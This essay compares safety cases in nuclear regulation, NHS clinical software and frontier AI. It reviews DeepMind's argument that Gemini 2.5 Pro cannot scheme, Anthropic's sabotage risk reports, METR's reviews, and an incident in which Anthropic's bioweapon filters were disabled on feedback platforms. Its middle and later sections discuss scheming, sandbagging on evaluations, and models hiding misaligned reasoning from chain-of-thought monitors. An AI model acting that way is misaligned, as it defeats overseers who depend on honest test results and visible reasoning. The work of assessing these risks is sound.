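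These cases are persuasive evidence about cost but weaker evidence about understanding, since a company might add a useless filter while knowing that it was useless. Fingleton also relied heavily on consultation responses and workshops, and did not reference the responses individually, so that people would speak openly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites the review to support the view that safety cases risk becoming detached from the understanding that responsible decisions need. The review does support that view with the judgement of well-informed people in the industry, but nobody on the taskforce tested what the owners of long safety cases could explain compared with the owners of short ones.

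Cutting the length could also do harm, because the design authority needs the reasons behind each decision, and a team told to halve a document may well delete the reasons and keep the conclusions. ONR describes a better arrangement, in which a short overall report can be understood on its own and refers to the detailed analysis. That would let a director read the report and an engineer find out, forty years later, why there are two pumps.

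Fingleton's proposal for defence sites deserves more caution. Defence organisations check safety cases in three "lines", and he found that the second and third were repeating the first's technical work. He recommended that the first line do most of the technical review, the second check the process and examine selected high-risk areas, and the third check that management arrangements work. This would save effort, but Haddon-Cave's list of common failings, which ONR reprints for its inspectors, includes audits that examine a safety case's process and neglect its substance. On the Nimrod, the later checkers relied on the first organisation's account of its own work. The second line's targeted technical checks are therefore the part of the proposal that is most important for the ministry to maintain.

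Fingleton reported in November 2025, and the UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations at the Budget soon afterwards. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government's implementation plan puts one lead regulator in charge of each nuclear project immediately and sets a target of completing every reform by the end of 2027.

ONR has since rewritten some of its guidance. Its June 2026 guide merges two earlier ones and cuts repetition, without fundamentally changing the standards for safety cases. In the draft principles, ONR renames the "basic safety objective" the "regulatory focus level" and states that nobody should treat it as a target or objective, which looks like a direct answer to Fingleton. In both documents, ONR also asks licensees to disclose significant use of AI in producing a safety case and to oversee what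 it generates. It may take years to find out whether safety cases will get shorter or their owners will know them better, since licensees normally review a whole case only once a decade.

### The clinical safety officer

Two NHS standards require organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy and use them. Both have legal backing under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The officer must be an experienced clinician with a current professional registration, such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and must know how to manage risk in a clinical setting.

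The officer oversees a hazard analysis much like those in other industries, but concerned only with harm to patients. The team plans the work and then identifies how the software could hurt a patient. For each hazard, the team records in a hazard log the possible causes, the effect on a patient, the measures that control it, and ratings of how severe and how likely the harm is before and after those measures. The team then writes a clinical safety case report, using the log and other evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for its intended use at a particular point, such as the day a hospital switches it on. The officer reviews and approves the report.

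The manufacturer passes its report and hazard log to the hospital, whose own officer starts from them and adds the hazards of local use. This division of labour is good in principle, because the hospital cannot test the software's code and the manufacturer cannot know local details, such as that one ward keeps its computers in the corridor.

The choice of a clinician is sensible too. A nurse will see what could happen if an allergy disappears from a record, which a programmer might miss. But clinical registration doesn't show that a person understands how the software could lose the allergy. The officer depends on engineers to explain that, and needs to know enough to recognise when their answer is reassuring but incomplete. ONR would call this being an intelligent customer and expects a licensee to have several people who can do it, whereas a small hospital may have only one officer, who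 also treats patients.

The current versions of the two standards date from 2018, before hospitals had language models to deploy, and NHS England has begun reviewing both. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended health information standards to IT suppliers, which should make it easier to hold a manufacturer to DCB0129.

### A tool that writes consultation notes

Some software listens to a consultation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and saves it. In its 2025 guidance on such tools, NHS England expects suppliers and hospitals to meet the two standards. The hospital and its figures below are invented.

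A patient mentions that she stopped taking a blood thinner in March, after a bleed, but the draft note lists the drug as current. If the doctor saves the note as it is, the next doctor may renew the prescription, and she may bleed again. Both officers would list this hazard, and both would probably name the doctor's check of the note as the control.

The manufacturer's officer knows how the tool performed in testing. They can find out how often it drops a word like "stopped", whether it does worse with some accents or in a noisy room, and what other customers have reported. The hospital's officer knows that the Tuesday clinic always runs late, that many patients there speak through an interpreter, and that the pharmacy takes its drug list from the note. Each knows facts that would change how the other rates the hazard.

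If the manufacturer rents its language model from another company, the manufacturer and both officers may know little about how that company trained the model or what will change in the next version. Barrett and colleagues point out that customers of frontier AI would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently provide one. The manufacturer can and should rerun its tests on each new version, but those tests only show how the model handles the consultations that someone thought to include.

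A change in how carefully doctors check the drafts can also go unnoticed. Suppose that one draft in 200 contains a serious error and the hospital produces 1,000 notes a day, or five serious errors daily. In the manufacturer's trial, doctors who know that researchers are watching catch 90% of them, so one reaches the record every two days. After three months of mostly excellent notes, the same doctors skim and catch only half. Now 2.5 serious errors a day reach the record, five times as many as in the trial, even though the software is as accurate as before.

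Boeing made a similar assumption when it used a reaction time from test flights to predict how airline pilots would behave. Here the manufacturer's safety case relies on the hospital's doctors, and the hospital's safety case relies on the manufacturer's trial of doctors, so the two documents can be consistent and both be wrong. A few months after the launch, the hospital's officer would learn more about this hazard by comparing a sample of saved notes with what patients said than by carefully rereading the manufacturer's report. The comparison would need recordings, patients' consent and a few hours of somebody's time each month.

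### When people leave, and when the signer doesn't understand

The nuclear rules provide much better for staff departures. A licensee has to identify the posts that matter for safety, plan for the loss of anyone who is the only person with a certain skill, and keep the reasons for the design in a form that successors can use. Under the NHS standards, a hospital that loses its officer has to appoint another, who inherits the hazard log and the safety case report. The new officer can learn from the log that doctors check every note, but not that the whole argument depends on that check, or that the Tuesday clinic was the place to worry about, unless the old officer wrote it down.

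Nuclear licensees have more access to their suppliers' knowledge than hospitals do, partly for commercial reasons. A licensee spends enough with a reactor designer to demand the right to inspect its expertise. A hospital may run hundreds of pieces of software, and it is one of many customers for each supplier. It receives the documents that DCB0129 requires, but its officer depends on the supplier's willingness to answer further questions.

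ONR has several chances to notice if the person who signs a nuclear safety case does not understand it. Its inspectors assess safety cases, can ask the licensee to explain the argument, and can stop work that the licensee cannot justify. The company bears the consequences, and the individual may bear few. Neither NHS standard requires a regulator to approve a safety case before a hospital starts using the software, so an officer's misunderstanding may go unnoticed until a patient is harmed. The officer is then easy to identify, having signed by name and holding a professional registration, and the rules risk blaming clinicians for faults they could not have seen.

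Each regime is therefore strong on a different half of the tracing condition. The NHS ensures that a particular person knows they are answerable, but gives them limited help in understanding the software. ONR works hard to ensure that the knowledge exists and survives, but is less insistent that any one person hold enough of it. If a hospital adopted only one thing from the nuclear rules, it should probably be the expectation that the customer can present the supplier's argument. An officer who had to explain to the hospital's board why the note-writing tool was safe, and answer questions, would soon discover which parts of the argument they had taken on trust.

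A design authority in every hospital would be far too expensive, but the nuclear sector has a precedent for sharing one. ONR notes that a central body under contract to the Ministry of Defence serves as the design authority for several sites that work with submarine reactors and nuclear warheads. A similar body for the NHS could study each widely used AI product once, maintain that knowledge as the product changed, and have enough purchasing power behind it to get answers from suppliers. Local officers would still have to know their own clinics, because a central team would not find out about local details such as the interpreters on Tuesday.

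## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, six outsiders published a review of a safety case from Google DeepMind. They had little information beyond a published paper, whereas a hospital's clinical safety officer can telephone the supplier. Their review is therefore a good test of how much competent readers can learn from a safety case alone.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. It covers the risk of scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Showing that a model has the right aims is very difficult, so Phuong and colleagues argued instead that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims.

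### The argument from inability

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had discussed inability as one of four kinds of argument that a developer could use. It suits weak systems well, because a developer can be confident that a system unable to cause harm is safe without knowing whether it would try.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out DeepMind's version, which has two premises:

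- A model with unintended aims could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about its own circumstances to make use of them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth, the situational awareness, or both.

If both premises are true, Gemini cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Phuong and colleagues supported the premise about what harm requires with published research and a comparison with human employees, and the premise about Gemini with tests on stand-in tasks, five for stealth and eleven for situational awareness.

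The safety case holds if the model lacks either ability, so it resembles the car brakes with two lanes and has the same weakness, that one cause can defeat both. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that the tests are wrong about stealth and a 10% chance that they are wrong about situational awareness. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and spoil both sets of results. If half of each 10% comes from shared causes like this, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%. Phuong and colleagues named sandbagging as a reason for doubt, but the reviewers found that Phuong's team had done nothing to rule it out.

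The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both abilities. Showing that it lacked one would be enough if severe harm required both, but the reviewers thought that premise was probably wrong. For example, a model needs less awareness of its own if its users supply the relevant information. Showing that Gemini lacked both would provide some margin if the premise is wrong.

### How the reviewers worked

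The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports than the six had with DeepMind.

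The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes its three perspectives. People build a sound argument under the positive perspective, then look for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and try to resolve them under the negative one. The residual perspective covers the doubts that remain, which somebody has to accept before the case is complete. The goal is a case in which no credible doubt could still change the conclusion.

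The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. They then checked the logic step by step, drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

It is hard to tell how much the method contributed. Barrett and colleagues report that many of their eventual concerns were already on their pooled lists from a first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more at this stage. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so the method may have helped even then. But they also dropped some good early points, including the concern that a model might be partially able to scheme, rather than simply able or unable. No second team reviewed the same paper using its own approach, so the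 result has the same limitation as Google's STPA pilot. Bloomfield is also an author of the review.

The pooled lists are encouraging for the integration question, though. Together, the reviewers saw more in the document than a typical member of the team saw alone, because they had different backgrounds.

### What was missing

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case supported. DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its testing, in connection with a finding that the model had not reached an alert threshold. But in its safety framework, the company describes its approach to this kind of risk as exploratory. The case might have informed a decision about whether to use the model, or it might have been research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research.

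This also means that outsiders cannot answer the signature question, because they can see who wrote the paper but not whether anyone with authority relied on it, or what that person understood. The reviewers recommend naming the organisation, not individual employees, as the author of such a case, since people find personal criticism uncomfortable. That is sensible for authors, but someone still has to sign the decision, and the tracing condition applies to that person.

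DeepMind also did not describe the system in enough detail. A company rarely uses a language model by itself. It adds instructions, memory, tools and software that lets the model carry out a series of steps, along with monitors and people who can intervene. The reviewers drew their own model of the system with eleven components and found that the tests mainly covered one of them, the language model. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

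The paper did not define "severe harm". In a separate document, DeepMind had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to set the threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

In checking the logic, the outside reviewers listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which they noted DeepMind had already identified. In identifying those 10, DeepMind did much better than BAE Systems, which did not tell its customer how many hazards were still open in the Nimrod safety case. But Phuong and colleagues did not estimate how much risk their own doubts left or explain why it was acceptable. *Defeater Cards*, a proposal from June 2026, recommends recording the reason for including or dismissing each defeater, so that reviewers can check the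 reasoning. With such a record, readers of DeepMind's case could have disagreed with particular judgements instead of having to guess at them.

Some of these faults are in the argument itself, while others may exist only because DeepMind did not publish everything it had:

| Gap | Could unpublished material fill it? |
|---|---|
| No stated decision | Yes, if DeepMind kept a record of how it used the case |
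| No model of the system or its internal use | Yes |
| No hazard log or estimate of the remaining risk | Yes |
| "Threat modelling and examples" cited as evidence but not shown | Possibly |
| Main claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | No, DeepMind would have to narrow the claim or extend the argument |
| Cited research does not show how much situational awareness severe harm requires | Only with different evidence |
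| Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are very similar | Only if DeepMind ran other tests |

The reviewers were careful about this distinction and repeatedly wrote that there might be documents they had not seen. An inspector from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation could ask for them. Outside readers can't learn what is in private documents from a safety case that depends on them, so for these readers the effect is the same whether or not the documents exist. DeepMind could have helped by stating that the documents existed and explaining their role in the argument, even if it had to keep the details secret.

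The review also came too late to affect the decision. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for Gemini's immediate successors over about four months, but the review took three months and appeared eleven months after the safety case. The period was short for good reason, since DeepMind was also working to make its models more useful, and a model is more useful if it understands its situation and plans well. If companies want outside reviews to influence a release, they will have to involve reviewers much earlier.

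### What a failed test is worth

Gemini did badly on many of the tests. The reviewers judged this evidence by asking whether the results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false.

When a model fails tests for a dangerous ability, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the ability depends on how often a model with the ability would also fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time and a model with it would fail only 20% of the time. A failure is then almost five times as likely from the harmless model, which makes it fairly strong evidence. But if the tests left out memory and tools that would help the dangerous model in real use, that model might fail 70% of the time. A failure would then be only about 1.4 times as likely from the harmless model, and would be very weak evidence.

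The reviewers rated the evidence in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked high-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests examined much the same thing, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

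The two people who did this work found it valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. That seems right, since a director learns little from a rating of "weak confirmation" but would know what to ask for next after learning that nine tests were nearly the same.

The premise about what severe harm requires has less support than the tests do. Phuong and colleagues argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers found that a short paragraph made this comparison without the threat modelling or examples indicated in the diagram of the argument.

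The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident required stealth, because ordinary controls let the change through.

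Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's meets it. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers accidents as well as sabotage, so the CrowdStrike example defeats the claim as worded. DeepMind could fairly reply that both losses were accidents and its argument was about deliberate sabotage. Even so, the example casts some doubt on that narrower argument, since controls that miss a damaging mistake might also miss a deliberate damaging change.

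### Understanding by doing the analysis

The reviewers checked DeepMind's account of how Gemini might cause harm and also brainstormed possible routes to harm themselves, partly to decide how much evidence to demand and partly to see whether DeepMind had left anything out. They found that some routes to severe harm would not require scheming. For instance, a model could be unreliable in an important job, or staff could rely on AI so much that they no longer understood the work well enough to notice when it went wrong. Someone who only checked each step of DeepMind's argument could easily have missed these routes, because the argument begins with scheming.

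Barrett and colleagues report that doing such work themselves was time-consuming but gave them a deeper understanding. It also kept them from adopting the developer's view of the problem before they had formed their own. They recommend that reviewers work individually first, then discuss their findings, and only then compare them with the developer's analysis.

This agrees with the experience of engineers who use STPA, but it is still the reviewers' own impression. Nobody compared what they could explain with what a careful reader could. Their understanding was also limited because they had to invent the system model they analysed, and a DeepMind engineer could probably have corrected their diagram in an afternoon. They may understand well how a company like Google could come to harm through a model like Gemini, but know much less about how Google actually uses it.

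The reviewers recognise that having a safety case does not show that the people responsible understand the risks. They advise future reviewers to look for evidence that the developer uses its case to build understanding rather than just filing it.

### How well people review safety arguments

Six capable people needed four person-months to examine one paper, which raises the question of how well ordinary reviews work. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their team independently read three published safety cases and mark faulty reasoning. They chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Switzerland, and managing all of Europe's airspace as a single system.

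In the safety case about vertical distance, one reviewer marked 15 fallacies and the other 18. Together they found 29 different fallacies, so only four were on both lists. Each found two examples of misleading language, but not the same two. In the single-airspace case they marked 10 and eight, with four in common. They thought the waste store's safety case had the best argument, and after discussion agreed on only two fallacies in it.

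The low overlap somewhat exaggerates the reviewers' disagreement. One reviewer stopped marking a repeated error after the first few instances, while the other marked every one. Greenwell and colleagues also used two readers to find more fallacies, not to measure consistency. Even so, an organisation that relies on a single reviewer should expect to miss a lot.

Both readers did notice the most important gap in the single-airspace case. It argued that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was, but it did not consider what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. Neither reader had to be an expert in air traffic to see this. A document can therefore help an outsider find a missing interaction if the argument is clear enough to show where the interaction should be. The 737 MAX assessments were not clear enough, because Boeing never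 set out its assumptions about the sensors, MCAS and the pilots side by side.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases and had an average of 16 years in the field. All 19 used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only five described a review in which someone checks whether each step of the reasoning follows, though others may do this without having mentioned it. Participants contrasted this kind of review with ones that mostly check spelling, grammar and notation. One participant thought people put too much trust in peer review.

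Another participant told Diemert and colleagues about a team that had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team looked for defeaters for the first time, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which were not easy to fix. This is one person's recollection, and the interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts. But the result is striking because the team had presumably already reviewed those cases.

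Participants did not know when to stop looking for defeaters, since there is always another possible doubt. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that safety cases often contain unstated assumptions, which makes defeaters hard to find systematically. Boeing's four-second assumption shows that writing an assumption down is useful but does not ensure that anyone will question it.

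*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that organisations using Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, find that it improves comprehension. The main contributors to the standard for that notation wrote the paper, and it reports users' experience rather than test results.

Practitioners are less sure. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). Four found the diagrams easy to understand and engage with, and one said of a diagram, "You can easily build it in your brain." But when participants rated four benefits by importance, ease of engagement came last, at 3.14 out of 5. They considered the biggest challenge to be navigating and understanding large safety cases, especially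 in graphical form. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and tables.

Both results could be true, since a diagram that is clear with ten boxes may be unreadable with a thousand. But Cheng and colleagues asked what people thought of the diagrams, and a person who finds a diagram easy may still be unable to explain the system, as the illusion of explanatory depth would predict. In a better experiment, researchers would give one group an argument as a diagram and a similar group the same argument as prose, remove a piece of evidence, and ask both groups which claims no longer hold.

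### The dispute over AI safety cases

The review supports much of what Feakins, Habli and Morgan say about frontier AI. Like the template they criticised, DeepMind's case goes straight from evidence to claims. In their counter-case, the reviewers argue against relying on tests of the finished product, which resembles the complaint that AI developers start their safety cases too late. They wanted evidence about how DeepMind controls changes to its models, protects the tests from interference, trains its safety staff, and resists commercial pressure to relax oversight.

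Feakins and colleagues conclude from such differences that if AI developers take the name "safety case" but leave out the methods, the record of nuclear power and aviation is no longer a reason to trust the result. They are right, and would be even if that record were better than the Nimrod suggests.

Some departures from established practice may not be mistakes. An aircraft engineer chooses the strength of a wing, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do by testing it, so their safety cases will have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that some older methods, especially quantitative ones, may not work well on frontier AI. But they point out that developers make choices that affect safety throughout development, such as which data to train on, and a safety case can record the reasons.

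They also criticise a proposal by Hilton and colleagues to write separate safety cases for different stages, such as a model's initial training. They object that decisions at one stage affect the others, and that splitting the case makes this harder to see. Kelly's contracts between modules would reduce the problem.

The reviewers' standards may be too demanding in one respect. They note that safety engineers typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of thumb from the Nimrod example, a developer would need about three billion trouble-free trials under realistic conditions to show this by testing alone. No frontier AI company could do that, and the reviewers acknowledge that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field, not just DeepMind. Their point about failure rates is still a good reason not to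 rely on tests alone, but it does not establish how much evidence would be enough.

I agree with the AI researchers Clymer and colleagues, who suggested that reviewers should consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. But DeepMind's reviewers in effect agreed with Clymer and colleagues, since their review included counter-cases, which served a similar purpose and produced some of its most useful criticism.

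Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would prefer companies to inform the public mainly through risk reports rather than safety cases. Risk reports collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He thinks this is worse in AI because a company that could not make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, so its staff would face pressure to make a bad case look good.

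Leveson made a similar objection about confirmation bias, and the DeepMind case contains some evidence of it. Phuong and colleagues cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. According to the reviewers, the same paper also describes failures that don't require it, which DeepMind left out. The omission could reflect bias, or those failures could have been outside the scope of a paper about scheming. But Phuong and colleagues also published ten objections to their conclusion, which they probably would not have done if they were merely defending it.

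Contrary to what Greenblatt fears, Joshua Clymer says in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post that collects researchers' opinions, that thinking about safety cases improved his understanding of how to reduce AI risks. It made him consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. However, Clymer was working out what a complete safety case would need and had no deadline for releasing a model. He also thinks risk reports are the better choice for now, because they are less work and more politically acceptable.

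An obvious objection to Greenblatt's view is that a risk report lets developers proceed if nobody has proved danger, when they should have to show that their models are safe. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but doubts that a weak safety case would make anyone stop a company. He also expects employees to look less hard for signs of danger if their job is to argue for safety. This prediction is plausible but untested. It also depends on who reads the case, since a regulator with the power to refuse permission could do so if the argument is weak.

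Greenblatt would still allow a company to include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it. This seems a good arrangement, because the critics need not be neutral either. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helped them find faults but may also have made them judge the evidence more harshly. A decision-maker would learn most from reading the developer's argument, the reviewers' criticism and the developer's reply together, but DeepMind's case went through only one round of review.

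## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could only guess at what the company had not published. METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's first risk report in 2025. It could read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, send the company questions and talk to its staff.

Anthropic's first risk report was effectively a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for those that Anthropic's safety policy might require in future.

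### What METR learned by asking

Bowman and colleagues considered nine pathways, or specific ways in which a model's sabotage could prepare the ground for a catastrophe. For each pathway they listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong each factor was. They also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, that counted against all nine:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
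- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

An error in one of these three claims could weaken all nine assessments, much as the failure of one power supply could disable both brake lanes. Nine of METR's twelve final objections concerned these claims.

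METR describes its process in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR started work on 20 August and commented on a version of the report dated 26 October. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind a ruling that the model had not reached one of the company's danger thresholds.

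METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected METR's conclusions to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One group of assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing suspicious things, it may learn to leave them out without changing its behaviour.

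Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

A reader with the full unredacted draft and plenty of time would not have discovered this, because the people who wrote the draft evidently did not know it. The facts must have been somewhere in the company, in training records or in the memory of whoever set up the training, but they got into the document only after someone outside asked a precise question. The correction also bears on METR's main disagreement with the report. METR thought Opus 4 could be hiding misaligned reasoning almost by instinct, without writing any of it down, and that this was more plausible if training had rewarded it for not writing such reasoning down.

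METR drew on other information outside the public text. It relied on redacted information to agree that the conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, a slightly newer model. It had Anthropic's private estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though it could not verify them directly. METR itself had already measured how long a task the models could manage.

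It is hard to say how much all this affected METR's verdict. METR found the evidence in the report clearly presented and reasonably complete, and agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. A good reader of the public version might well have agreed too, but could not have learned that one of the argument's assumptions had been wrong until somebody asked about it.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. None of these was serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. The drop shows that the review changed the report before publication, whereas the review of DeepMind's safety case came too late to change it. The drop is only a rough measure of improvement, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic settled some of the old ones in conversation or in separate written answers. Later readers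 of the report may not be able to find what METR learned from those exchanges.

One of the issues that METR classed as minor looks more important from a signer's point of view. Bowman and colleagues often gave several kinds of evidence for a claim without making clear which ones the conclusion depended on. A person who understands a subject can tell what to worry about when circumstances change, and someone who approved the report would have struggled to work that out from it.

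The interviews were the least developed part of the process. METR wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their own answers would match. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. This is a good design because it tests what people know separately from what their employer has written down. But METR had managed only one such interview by the time it published, so the fact that it noticed no substantial inconsistencies is only mildly reassuring.

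### A conclusion that was right for other reasons

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made risk reports a regular duty in February 2026. That month's *Risk Report* (2026) covered four kinds of catastrophic risk and all of Anthropic's models, including any that only its own staff used. In one section, Anthropic argued that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model.

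METR reviewed this section in May 2026 and accepted the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The argument covered only models that could fully automate research, so it left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before then. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

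The survey's small size was probably a bigger problem than the miscount, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose Anthropic asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. Nine answer no and one leaves the question blank. If the blank counts as a no, the result is zero out of ten, and up to 26% of all the company's researchers could still think the answer is yes (at 95% confidence). If the blank is excluded, the result is zero out of nine and the limit is 28%. Either way, a substantial minority could disagree. The miscount does harm because a director who reads "zero out of ten" has no reason to ask what the researcher who left the question blank thought.

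METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic then drafted changes to the section, but METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR had agreed with a separate report on sabotage by the same model for a similar reason, and would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

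The decision to use Opus 4.6 was probably sound, although the report supporting it was not. Whoever approved the report in February could not have known how the next few months would go, but they may have known the model's limits in some other way. Engineers who use a model all day learn where it breaks down, and a chief executive can ask them. In that case, the only failure was in the report. Otherwise, the approvers believed the survey and were lucky, and the same process could approve a dangerous model with just as much confidence.

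Experience after release is also better evidence for some conclusions than for others. If a model could replace whole teams of researchers, somebody would very likely notice within weeks, so the absence of reports is fairly strong evidence that it can't. A few weeks without an incident are much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes; the Nimrod flew for more than 30 years before the fire on XV230. A company can rely on this kind of evidence only while its models are too weak to do great harm in the weeks it takes to collect.

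### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and describes the company's models as of 15 July. Its most important disclosure for anyone who had relied on the February report concerned biological weapons.

In February, Anthropic described its protections against people using its stronger models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and manual vetting of any users exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

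According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters had not been running on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these protections, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

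The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the filter's blocking and the logging that served as a check on the filter. Conversations that should have raised an alarm therefore never reached a reviewer.

The February report was accurate about most of the company's customers, but it left out a large group of other people who used the same models. Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low.

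To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found nothing clearly concerning, though a handful touched on knowledge that could be used for good or harm. This is decent evidence that nobody got much help, as long as Sonnet 5 is good at recognising such conversations. But Anthropic also concluded from the discovery that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

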